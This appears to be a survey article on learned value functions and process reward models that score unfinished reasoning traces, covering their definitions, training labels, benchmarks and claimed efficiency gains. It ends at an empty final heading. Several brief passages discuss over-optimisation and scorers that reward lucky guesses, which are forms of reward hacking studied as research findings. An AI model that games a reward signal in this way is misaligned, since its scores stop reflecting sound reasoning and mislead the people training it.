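# Learned value functions for scoring partial reasoning in language models, and whether they make reasoning more efficient

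## What it means to score unfinished reasoning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does far better on problems that take several steps, such as those in mathematics or programming, when it writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) solved 20.6% of a set of school word problems with written steps and 5.2% without them.

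Every token of reasoning takes computing time, and many tokens go into attempts that went wrong early on. One response is to train a second model, called a scorer, that reads the reasoning, often before it is complete, and returns a number. A program can use this number to choose among several attempts, drop one that looks hopeless, or decide which partial attempt to extend. The number can also serve as a reward during training. Whether a scorer makes reasoning more efficient depends first on what its number means, and published scorers differ on this more than their shared names suggest.

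### Value and advantage

The language model that writes the reasoning is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A trace is one complete chain of thought with its final answer. A prefix is the problem statement plus the beginning of a trace, up to some point before its end. A rollout is a completion that the policy samples from a prefix, ending in a final answer. Because the sampling is random, two rollouts from the same prefix can end in different answers.

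A finished trace earns a final reward R, which is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The value of a prefix s under a policy π is the average final reward over all the ways the policy might continue:

V(s) = E[R | s, π]

E stands for the expected, or average, result. Since R can only be 0 or 1, the value is the probability that this policy, continuing from this prefix, reaches a correct answer. If 63 of 100 rollouts from a prefix reach a correct answer, its value is about 0.63. Before the first step, the value is the policy's success rate on the problem. After the last step, it equals R because the answer is then fixed.

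The advantage of a step is the change in value that the step brings about:

A(s, step) = V(s with the step added) − V(s)

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call this quantity progress in *Rewarding Progress*. By definition, the advantage averages to zero over the next steps the policy itself might write, because V(s) is already the average value after those steps. Along any single trace, the advantages add up to R minus the starting value.

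Suppose a policy is asked how much a school must pay for 150 pens if the shop sells them only in full boxes of 12, at $9 a box. The answer is $117, for 13 boxes. The policy solves this problem 60% of the time, and in this attempt it writes the four steps below, which are shown with invented values.

| Step | Text | True? | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (the problem only) | | 0.60 | |
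| 1 | The school needs 150 pens and each box holds 12. | Yes | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 150 ÷ 12 = 12.5, so the school must buy 13 boxes. | Yes | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 13 × 9 = 107. | No | 0.30 | −0.55 |
| 4 | Check: 10 × 9 = 90 and 3 × 9 = 27, which makes 117, not 107. The school pays $117. | Yes | 1.00 | +0.70 |

Step 1 restates the question, so the chance of success does not change. Step 2 handles the half box correctly, which is the trap in the problem, so the chance rises. The slip in step 3 cuts the chance by more than half, but not to zero, because this policy corrects the slip in three rollouts out of ten. Step 4 is one of those corrections. The four advantages sum to 0.40, which is the final value of 1 minus the starting value of 0.60.

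### Correctness and value come apart

A teacher marking the same trace would ask the simpler question of whether each step is right. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sharply distinguishes this question from that of value. The text already written settles whether a step is correct, while value is a forecast about text the model has yet to write.

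Step 1 of the pen trace is correct but useless. A score based only on correctness would rate it the same as step 2, which is also correct but moves the solution forward. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, hired people to label the steps of mathematical solutions as positive, neutral or negative. A "neutral" step was correct and reasonable, a "positive" step also moved towards the solution, and anything else was "negative". In an early phase, the labellers chose among alternative steps as a solution grew, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". A scorer that checks only for correctness would give all of these steps full marks. Setlur and colleagues object to rewarding correctness for a different reason, which is that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect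 steps to find the right answer.

Step 3 raises the harder question of how to label what comes after a mistake. The usual convention is to label the whole prefix. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) formally defines every longer prefix built on one that contains an error as wrong too, so scoring a trace amounts to finding its first error. The reason, according to Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, is that a step's correctness becomes ambiguous once an earlier step has failed. However, this convention marks step 4 of the pen trace as wrong, even though step 4 repairs the slip and ends in the right answer.

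Models often correct their own mistakes in long chains of thought. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the convention with two rules. A step that builds on a mistake counts as wrong, while a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach counts as correct. They also tested three published scorers on traces that all ended in the right answer. The best scorer accepted 98% of the traces without errors and 88% of those with a repaired error. For another, the rate fell from 79% to 27%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that stop at the first mistake and so contain no recoveries.

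The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, when a policy gets the right answer from bad steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The trace contains the statement that there are "2 days in a day" but still reaches the correct answer, 12. A perfect forecast of success would give the prefix containing this error a high score, even though anyone using the trace to teach a child would want it to score low.

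A second major difference between value and correctness is that value depends on which policy continues the trace. The claim that 13 × 9 = 107 is false regardless of the policy, but the value of the prefix that ends in step 3 might be 0.02 under a policy that never checks its arithmetic and 0.97 under one that checks everything. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines the success probability of a partial trace "under a language model". It notes that this probability also depends on the inference method, such as whether the policy answers once or many times, and that a typical scorer receives neither the policy nor the method as input. The scorer's estimate therefore in effect assumes an average policy resembling those in its training data. Yang and colleagues found that labels shift when a different model writes the rollouts.

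Setlur and colleagues treat this dependence as a design choice. They measure progress under a separate policy, called the prover, and ask which prover gives the most useful signal. A very strong prover is a bad choice because it succeeds from almost any prefix, so good and bad steps both show an advantage near zero. The same happens with a very weak prover, which fails from every prefix.

These distinctions affect how to compute a single score for a whole trace. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores together, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct, but not if each score is a value. The values after the four pen steps multiply to 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.30 × 1.00, or about 0.15, even though the finished trace has the right answer. The last value, 1.00, already reflects all the earlier steps. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, choosing traces by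 the last score worked better than using the product or the minimum when the scorers had learned from rollouts. The product and the minimum worked better when the scorers had learned from human labels or another language model's verdicts.

### Kinds of scorer and the baselines they must beat

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained only on whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) rates each step of a trace. A value model learns to predict the value of a prefix. A critic is a value model trained alongside the policy during reinforcement learning, as in PPO. GRPO, an alternative algorithm, does not use a critic.

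These categories overlap. An ORM can be trained to predict the final outcome after every token, not just the last. Many training traces pass through similar prefixes, some ending well and some badly, so the prediction with the smallest average error is the proportion that end well, which is V(s). Such an ORM is therefore a value model, at least for the policy that generated its training traces.

The term "PRM" is used even more loosely. Gadetsky and colleagues use it for step correctness and warn in a footnote that others use it for value. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, defines the process reward as the probability that the prefix leads to a correct final answer. *AgentPRM* (2025), which covers models that carry out tasks such as web shopping, requires the score to reflect both the chance of eventual success ("promise") and the change from step to step ("progress").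 Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, let the score stand for "correctness, plausibility, or progress". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, sort scorers by what their labels measure, which is more informative than the name. They also describe a few scorers with two separate outputs, one for correctness and one for future success.

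The simplest use for a scorer is to choose among finished traces. In best-of-N, the policy samples N traces for a problem and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Majority voting also samples N traces but takes the most common final answer, so it needs no scorer. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of the traces that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

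Majority voting, best-of-N and weighted voting can give three different results. Suppose the policy generates six traces for the pen problem. Three allow a fractional number of boxes and answer $112.50, with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Two answer $117, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6. One rounds down to 12 boxes and answers $108, and the scorer wrongly gives it 0.9. Majority voting returns $112.50 and best-of-N returns $108. Weighted voting returns the correct $117, because its scores total 1.3, compared with 0.9 for $108 and 0.7 for $112.50. In this example, combining votes with scores overcomes both the single bad score and the popular mistake. In practice, Uesato and colleagues found weighted voting about one percentage point better than taking the top-scored trace, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from it over their PRM alone.

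Majority voting is an important baseline because it needs almost no extra compute once the traces exist and is hard to beat, although it works only where answers can match exactly. When Zhang and colleagues first trained PRMs with the common recipes, majority voting over eight traces averaged 66.2% across seven benchmarks, while their best PRM reached 65.5% on the same traces.

All of these methods use only the relative size of the scores. A scorer that inflates every probability can still rank traces perfectly, as Park and colleagues note. But it would fail at tasks that depend on the number itself, such as deciding whether a prefix with a predicted 70% chance of success should get more computing time.

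### Where the approach came from

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern with a verifier for GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on the problems, sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then used these marks to train the verifier to predict success after every token, and they call it "a token-level value function". A version that predicted only once, at the end of the solution, learned faster at first but soon began to overfit, or memorise its training examples, and the token-level version finished ahead. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions per problem. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter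 model without one.

In the same experiments, accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to about 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a large enough pool contains wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. This was the first sign of a recurring problem called over-optimisation, which means raising a score until it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure.

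Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind then compared outcome and process feedback on the same problems. They trained an ORM on final answers and a PRM on human annotations marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 sampled solutions. With weighted voting over 96 traces per problem, 14.8% of final answers were wrong using the ORM and 14.1% using the PRM, compared with 22.3% for plain majority voting. Among traces with correct answers, 4.4% contained a faulty step using the ORM and 3.5% using the PRM. These results don't isolate the effect of process feedback, because the PRM started from the ORM's parameters and so benefited from both kinds of label.

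Their oddest finding concerns the difference between correctness and value. The ORM had never seen a step label, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a network can spot a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer internally, and they caution that the effect may be specific to this kind of problem. Another reason to expect the effect here is that, as Cobbe and colleagues had observed of the models of the day, solutions that "veer off-course quickly become unrecoverable". If a policy never recovers from an error, the value drops to almost nothing at the first mistake, so predicting success is nearly the same as checking correctness. Early researchers could therefore treat the two as the same with little harm, but the distinction matters more for policies that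 go back and repair their own work.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder competition-style problems and far more human labels (the PRM800K dataset). The PRM clearly beat the ORM, which was only slightly better than majority voting. Given up to 1,860 traces per problem, the PRM selected a correct answer on 78.2% of the test problems, and its lead grew with the number of traces. Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues' results to scale, arguing that a small amount of process feedback performs about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and that more process feedback performs better.

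### What "more efficient" can mean

Later work often aims mainly to save computing time, which was not the main goal of any of these three papers. The claim that a scorer makes reasoning more efficient can mean that the system generates fewer tokens for the same accuracy, that it reaches higher accuracy with the same computing budget, or that the policy needs fewer training samples to reach a given skill level.

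Setlur and colleagues report that search guided by their scorer was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient as ranking finished traces with an ORM, and more than 8% more accurate at an equal budget. In reinforcement learning, adding their step rewards gave the same results with a fifth to a sixth of the samples. All of these figures are comparisons with an ORM, so they do not measure the gain over majority voting.

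The first two meanings can both be read from a graph of accuracy against compute budget for two methods. The vertical gap between the curves is the gain in accuracy, and the horizontal gap is the saving in compute. Where the curves are nearly flat, as they tend to be at large budgets, a gain of one percentage point can correspond to a severalfold saving. A reported saving in compute therefore means little without the accuracy at which it was measured. The saving in training samples is different because it reduces the one-time work of training, and the resulting policy may write traces just as long as before.

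An estimate of efficiency also has to include the scorer, which needs labels and training before it can save any compute and then has to read every prefix it rates. Cobbe and colleagues describe their verifier as worth roughly a thirtyfold increase in model size. That is fair in terms of model size, but their method can still use more compute than the larger model. The compute needed to generate a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so generating a hundred traces from a 6-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 times as much compute as generating one trace of the same length from a 175-billion-parameter model, excluding the verifier's own compute.

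## How the scorers are trained

A scorer usually starts as an ordinary language model, which can already follow a mathematical argument to some degree. Its developers keep the network and change only the output. Zhang and colleagues replaced the part of their model that predicts the next token with two small layers that return a number after each step. Lightman and colleagues left the network's structure unchanged, trained it to write a one-token verdict after each step, and used the probability of a favourable verdict as the score. A language model processes text from left to right, so in both designs one pass over a finished trace gives a score for every prefix.

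Training requires traces in which each step i has a label yᵢ, with 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. The scorer returns a score rᵢ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over the steps of the trace:

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

If a step has the label 1, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so the loss is largest when the scorer is confidently wrong. The label can also be a fraction such as 0.75, and the loss is then lowest when the score equals the label. Zheng and colleagues also describe a pairwise loss, which takes two candidate steps and depends only on how much higher the better step scores than the other.

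With any of these losses, the same network will learn to score either whether the reasoning so far is correct or how likely it is to succeed, depending on where the labels came from.

### Human labels

PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to steer them towards one method. Before the main phase, each labeller had to mark 30 trial problems and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Labellers stopped at the first bad step in each solution. This kept the cost down, and it meant that the only information step labels added to a final-answer label was the position of the first mistake.

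Many wrong solutions contain obvious errors, and a scorer learns little from labels on those. In each of ten rounds, the researchers ranked new solutions with their current best PRM and sent the labellers the highest-rated ones that had a wrong final answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. Only 13% of the solutions from this phase end in a correct answer, although 74% of the steps are correct.

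To estimate the benefit of this selection, Lightman and colleagues used their largest PRM in place of human labellers and trained much smaller scorers on its labels. Selected solutions were about 2.6 times as data-efficient as solutions chosen at random. Using the PRM as the labeller also allowed a cleaner comparison between process and outcome labels than Uesato and colleagues had managed. On identical sets of solutions, scorers trained on the large PRM's step labels outperformed those trained on final-answer checks at every amount of data. They also outperformed scorers trained on outcome labels from the same PRM, so the advantage did not come only from catching solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

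### Monte Carlo labels

Human labelling on this scale is expensive, and the labels reflect the tendencies of the one model that wrote the solutions. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates the labels automatically instead. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is what a value function estimates, and measures it by Monte Carlo sampling. A second language model, the completer, samples several continuations of the solution from the end of the step, and a program counts how many reach the reference answer. The soft label is the fraction that do, and the hard label is 1 if any do and 0 otherwise.

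*Math-Shepherd* sampled solutions from two models for its training set and used eight completions to label each step, so a ten-step solution takes 80 completions to label. The set contains about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a prefix's value. If six of the eight reach the right answer, the estimated value is 6/8 = 0.75, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15, so the true value could easily be between about 0.4 and 0.9. The change in value between two neighbouring steps is harder to measure because both estimates are noisy. If both values are near 0.75, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22. In the pen problem from the previous section, eight rollouts per prefix would usually reveal the slip that cut the value from 0.85 to 0.30, but the correct step that raised it from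 0.60 to 0.85 would barely stand out from the noise. Detecting a change of 0.05 at two standard errors would take about 600 rollouts from each prefix, which is a serious obstacle to labelling advantages, as Setlur and colleagues do.

Noise does less damage to soft labels than these figures suggest, because the errors go in both directions and a network trained on many similar prefixes averages them out. Hard labels have errors that do not average out. The slip in the pen problem leaves a value of 0.30, so at least one of eight rollouts succeeds 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), and the step is nearly always labeled good. If a problem is so hard that only one rollout in ten succeeds even after a correct step, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the step is then labeled bad. Extra rollouts make the second kind of error rarer but the first kind more common.

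*Math-Shepherd* found signs of this in 160 GSM8K steps labeled by hand. With a strong completer and four rollouts per step, hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. The match got worse with more rollouts, which the paper attributes to false positives, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. Even so, scorers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well. Larger completers gave better labels, and one that had not been trained on the questions gave much worse labels.

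### Finding the first error by halving

Much of this computation goes to steps far from the mistake. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents OmegaPRM, a method that locates the first error by binary search instead. Suppose an eight-step solution reaches a wrong answer and its first error is at step 7. The algorithm samples rollouts from the end of step 4. Some succeed, so it treats the first four steps as correct and moves on to step 6. Some rollouts succeed from there too, but none succeed from step 7, so the algorithm locates the error at step 7 after three batches of rollouts rather than eight. For M steps and k rollouts per batch, the number of rollouts grows in proportion to k log M instead of kM.

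OmegaPRM also keeps every rollout in a tree, so that later searches can branch off from earlier ones. It gives priority to wrong answers that followed prefixes with a high estimated value, on the reasoning that the policy should have avoided those mistakes, much as Lightman and colleagues picked convincing wrong answers for their labellers. With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labelled examples and the step-by-step method produced 200,000. However, examples from the same tree share much of their text, so the gain in useful information is probably less than 75-fold.

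Luo and colleagues state that the search assumes there are no false positives or negatives. At least one rollout must succeed from every prefix before the error, and none from any prefix after it. A policy that corrects its own mistakes violates the second condition. In the pen problem, if rollouts succeeded after the arithmetic error, the search would move past it to later steps. The method therefore suits the short solutions of 2024, which rarely recovered from an error, better than long chains of thought with many second attempts.

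Luo and colleagues trained a PRM on 1.5 million of these examples and used its scores to weight votes among 64 traces per problem. This raised their Gemini Pro model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% with a single answer to 69.4%. Plain majority voting reached 67.2%, so the scorer added 2.2 of the 18.4 points. A scorer trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points over majority voting.

### Labels from a judge

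Another language model can label the steps directly. Zhang and colleagues gave 860,000 solutions to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, and asked it to check each step. The resulting labels indicate a step's correctness rather than its value, and their accuracy is limited by the model's mathematical ability.

Labels also depend on how clear the marking criterion is. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that search documents before they answer, and it takes its labels from a judge model, QwQ-32B. When the researchers marked 50 traces themselves, their labels agreed with the judge's 84% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a passage added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up just 10% of the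 audit, but they are the kind of step most PRMs are built to score.

*LeanPRM* (2026) uses a proof checker as a much stricter judge. It pairs each step with a line of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and counts the step as correct if Lean accepts the line. The label no longer depends on a judge's opinion, but translating the step into Lean can introduce new errors. For example, one step relied on the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but it was labeled as a misapplied theorem because the Lean line named the result in a form that the software library did not accept.

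### How the label types compare

ProcessBench and PRMBench have become the usual tests of whether a scorer can find mistakes. In ProcessBench, the scorer is given a complete solution and must identify the first wrong step or report that all steps are correct. The problems range from GSM8K to olympiad level. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. A scorer that marks every step correct therefore gets an F1 of 0, because its accuracy is 100% on correct solutions but 0% on the others. PRMBench labels errors by type, grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, a language model created these errors by altering reasoning steps, and people then verified the alterations.

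Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on each of the three label sources and compared them on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight traces across seven sets of problems. The table's last two columns break down the results for ProcessBench's hardest problems, which come from a collection called Omni-MATH.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best of 8 (%) | ProcessBench (F1) | Omni-MATH errors located (%) | Omni-MATH sound solutions accepted (%) |
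|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 4 | 95 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12 | 54 |
| Judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 22 | 95 |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 30 | 86 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even though they were the fewest and all came from MATH problems. The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because only the labels differ, and the judge's labels scored about six points higher than those from rollouts.

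The rollout scorer trained on the new data rejected nearly half of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. This would be expected from a forecast of success, because when the completer rarely solves a problem, the value stays low even after a perfect step. On GSM8K, where the completer rarely fails, the same scorer had an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the scorer trained on human labels. The scorer trained on *Math-Shepherd* data accepted almost everything. ProcessBench tests correctness, which the human and judge labels were meant to mark but the rollout labels were not. The result is therefore good evidence against using rollout labels to locate mistakes, but much weaker evidence against using them to forecast success.

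The ranking changes when the scorers are used to choose among finished traces. The scorer trained on the new rollout labels came first and the one trained on human labels came third, but all four were within 1.6 points of each other and below majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge put the first error in the same place. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a scorer trained on them matched the judge-trained one on ProcessBench. Using the same filter on a larger set, they trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the much larger judge that had supplied its labels. Filtering for agreement between two flawed sources therefore produced a scorer better than one of them. This PRM also beat majority voting in best-of-8 by 1.4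 points. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 69.3% in best-of-8, but an ORM of the same size reached 68.9%, so step labels seem to add little at that scale if the only task is to choose among finished answers.

Filtering may also explain why studies disagree about hard and soft labels. Luo and colleagues found soft labels clearly better at classifying steps, with 70.1% accuracy against 63.3%. *Math-Shepherd* found no real difference, and neither did Zhang and colleagues before they filtered their data. After filtering, hard labels performed much better. Zhang and colleagues argue that a correct step should get a full score, and that a soft label such as 0.4 on a hard problem blurs the line between correct and incorrect. Filtering with the judge removes most of the false positives, which are the main weakness of hard labels, but it doesn't fix this problem with soft labels. Zhang and colleagues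 also tried requiring two or more of the eight rollouts to succeed before a step counted as good, and each increase in the threshold made the results worse.

Benchmark scores also depend on what counts as a mistake. The labels in *LeanPRM* mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. A scorer trained on *LeanPRM*'s stricter labels should therefore flag mistakes too early by ProcessBench's standard. Across three successive versions of the scorer, the number of early flags rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* attributes most of the scorer's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference in rules, but does not test the explanation directly.

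### Training without steps

All of these methods require reasoning to be divided into steps, but a long chain of thought, which may run to thousands of tokens of false starts and checks, often has no clear boundaries between them. Labelling every paragraph would also take too much compute, since a trace with 200 paragraph breaks would need 1,600 rollouts at eight per break.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did not divide reasoning into steps. They began with 94,000 mathematics problems and removed those with unclear or uncheckable answers, which left about 50,000. For each problem they sampled a total of 14 traces from four reasoning models of the same family, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They cut each trace at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model complete each prefix once, which gave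 56 completions per problem. They classed each completion as correct, incorrect, or unfinished because it ran past the length limit. They then discarded the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 completions failed. This left about 2.5 million completions of 45,000 problems, with more than 30 billion tokens in total.

The value model is a classifier, also with 1.5 billion parameters, that predicts the class after every token of the completion. For a completion of n tokens that ended in class c, the loss is

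L = −(1/n) Σₕ log pₕ(c)

where pₕ(c) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c after reading the problem, the prefix and the first h tokens of the completion. Every token supplies a training example because the rest of a completion is itself a rollout from that point. Wang and colleagues found this detail important for performance. At test time, the value of a prefix is the probability of the class "correct".

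A single rollout gives the noisiest possible label, since it can only be 0 or 1. This method relies on the network to average out the noise across millions of related prefixes. For a fixed number of rollouts, it covers a wider variety of prefixes but labels each one less exactly.

The small model wrote all the completions, so the score predicts that model's success, even on a prefix that the 32-billion-parameter model wrote. Because of the final filter, the value model also never trained on problems that the small model could not solve at all. Despite both limitations, it guided search better than two published PRMs with more than four times as many parameters.

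### Scorers that write out their checks

The scorers described so far produce a score in one pass, without writing out any reasoning. A generative PRM first writes a check of the step, then gives its verdict. The check is meant to help the PRM in the same way that a chain of thought helps a policy.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added executable code to the written check. For each step, the scorer analyses the reasoning in words, writes a short program to test it, and receives the program's output. It then answers whether the step is correct, and the score is the probability of "Yes". For the pen problem, the program could compute 13 × 9 and return 117. The scorer can also repeat the check several times and average the results, so its accuracy can improve with more computing time. With repeated checks, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored higher on ProcessBench than Zhang and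 colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM.

GenPRM's training labels are designed to catch false steps that the completer can recover from. Zhao and colleagues divide the value after a step by the value before it and call the step good if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the pen problem, the second step has a ratio of 0.85/0.60, or 1.42, and passes. The slip has a ratio of 0.30/0.85, or 0.35, and fails, although a hard label would almost certainly have passed it. Zhao and colleagues also tried requiring a ratio above 1, so that every step had to make progress, but this worked poorly. Two likely reasons are that the rule fails correct steps that only restate the question and that noise alone pushes many ratios below 1.

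Ratios of noisy estimates are even noisier, so Zhao and colleagues used 32 to 128 rollouts per step, with the most on the hardest problems. They then had QwQ-32B generate example checks, including code, for the scorer to imitate. They discarded every solution where QwQ-32B's verdict on any step disagreed with the ratio label. This removed about half the data and left 23,000 training examples from only 7,500 MATH problems.

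*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models that already reason at length to verify every step of a solution in writing. The resulting scorer, ThinkPRM, used only about 8,000 labels, 1% of those in PRM800K, yet it outperformed conventional scorers on ProcessBench and in best-of-N. It also outperformed a language model prompted to act as judge, by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench with the same number of tokens. So few labels may be enough because the base model can already do most of the checking and needs them mainly to learn the task. However, ThinkPRM has to generate much more text than a conventional scorer each time it runs.

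### Cheaper labels and labels from outcomes alone

Several methods from 2026 try to get step labels without people, judges or large numbers of rollouts. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, read the labels off a language model's own probabilities. They measure how much a step raises the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and subtract the average rise for a few wrong answers:

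label = log [p(right | step) / p(right)] − average of log [p(wrong | step) / p(wrong)]

Suppose a model gives probability 0.2 to the correct answer, $117, and 0.4 to the popular wrong answer, $112.50, before the step about buying 13 boxes. If the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.1 after the step, its label is log 2.5 − log 0.25, or about 2.3. A step that only restates the question would get a label near zero. The raw labels are then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

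The model only has to read the candidate answers, not write new solutions. Lee and colleagues cut labelling time by 84% and generated tokens by 98% compared with running eight rollouts per step. The resulting scorer reached 58.8 on PRMBench, against 38.8 for one trained on rollout labels for the same solutions. The two were almost level on a test of telling correct steps from incorrect ones, at 0.765 and 0.759 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so the gain depends heavily on the test. The labels are unreliable for the opening steps, because an early step may set up the whole solution without making the model any better at guessing the answer immediately. Using rollouts for the first step and probabilities for the rest raised the PRMBench score to 60.7 and took 30% of the time needed to label every step with rollouts.

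*The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a step scorer from final answers alone. The scorer gives each prefix a probability pₜ that it contains an error, and a formula combines these into one prediction for the whole trace. Using the highest probability as the prediction failed, even though one error is enough to spoil a trace. The last prefix contains the whole solution and is enough to predict the outcome, so the scorer turned into an ORM, giving a meaningful probability for that prefix and a trivial value for all the others.

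The remedy is a weighted average in which suspicious prefixes count for more:

prediction = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, the plain average is 0.45 and the maximum is 0.80. With α = 0.5 the prediction is 0.66. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the early ones still affect the prediction. A sound opening appears in both successful and failed traces, and training on the successful ones lowers its predicted error probability, while a faulty prefix appears mainly in failed traces. The paper proves that, if α is small enough and sound prefixes do not occur overwhelmingly in failed traces, the loss is lowest when every prefix has its true label. However, because the training signal is still the final answer, a trace that reaches the right answer through a faulty step trains the scorer to rate that step as sound.

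*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) ties the scores to the outcome differently, but still requires the position of the first error. Its scorer estimates the chance hₜ that step t goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance that the trace is still sound after step t is the product of the terms (1 − hₖ) for all steps so far, and training matches the product for the full trace to the final result. Scores from different problems are then all probabilities of the same event, which makes them easier to compare. When the researchers ranked traces from many problems together, correct ones ranked higher than with a standard PRM trained on the same data. However, the score cannot rise when a later step corrects an error. If the four pen steps have risks of 0.02, 0.02, 0.9 and 0.1, the product falls to about 0.10 at the slip and then to 0.09 at the step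 that corrects it.

### Sound steps or right answers?

Nearly all of these training methods use the final answer in some way, and even the labellers of PRM800K could see it. A scorer might therefore learn to recognise traces that end in a correct answer while giving little weight to the steps that led there.

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the PRMs available in early 2025 tended to miss faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer. ProcessBench includes 521 such solutions. On average across its four sets of problems, a scorer trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels located the faulty step in 3.8% of them, one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and Zhang and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered data, in 53.9%. Four of the published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of traces, which suggests that they were largely grading the answer.

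Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write several solutions to each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. A program checked the final answers, and human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers and code execution, judged whether the intermediate steps were valid. The researchers then scored the solutions with two PRMs, one of them trained on PRM800K. The scores followed the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Solutions with right answers scored about equally well whether or not their reasoning was sound, and those with wrong answers scored about equally badly either way.

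Human step labels did not prevent this, possibly because of how Lightman and colleagues chose their solutions. About 86% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a wrong answer, so the dataset has few examples of a bad step followed by a right answer, and a scorer can do well in training by treating the two as incompatible. However, the test covered only two PRMs and left out the filtered model that had done better on these cases. Its designers were also arguing for their own new training reward.

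A scorer's bias toward lucky guesses does no harm in best-of-N selection, where only the final answer has to be right. But if the score is used as a training reward, the bias will reward the policy for guessing.

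## What theory says a score can save

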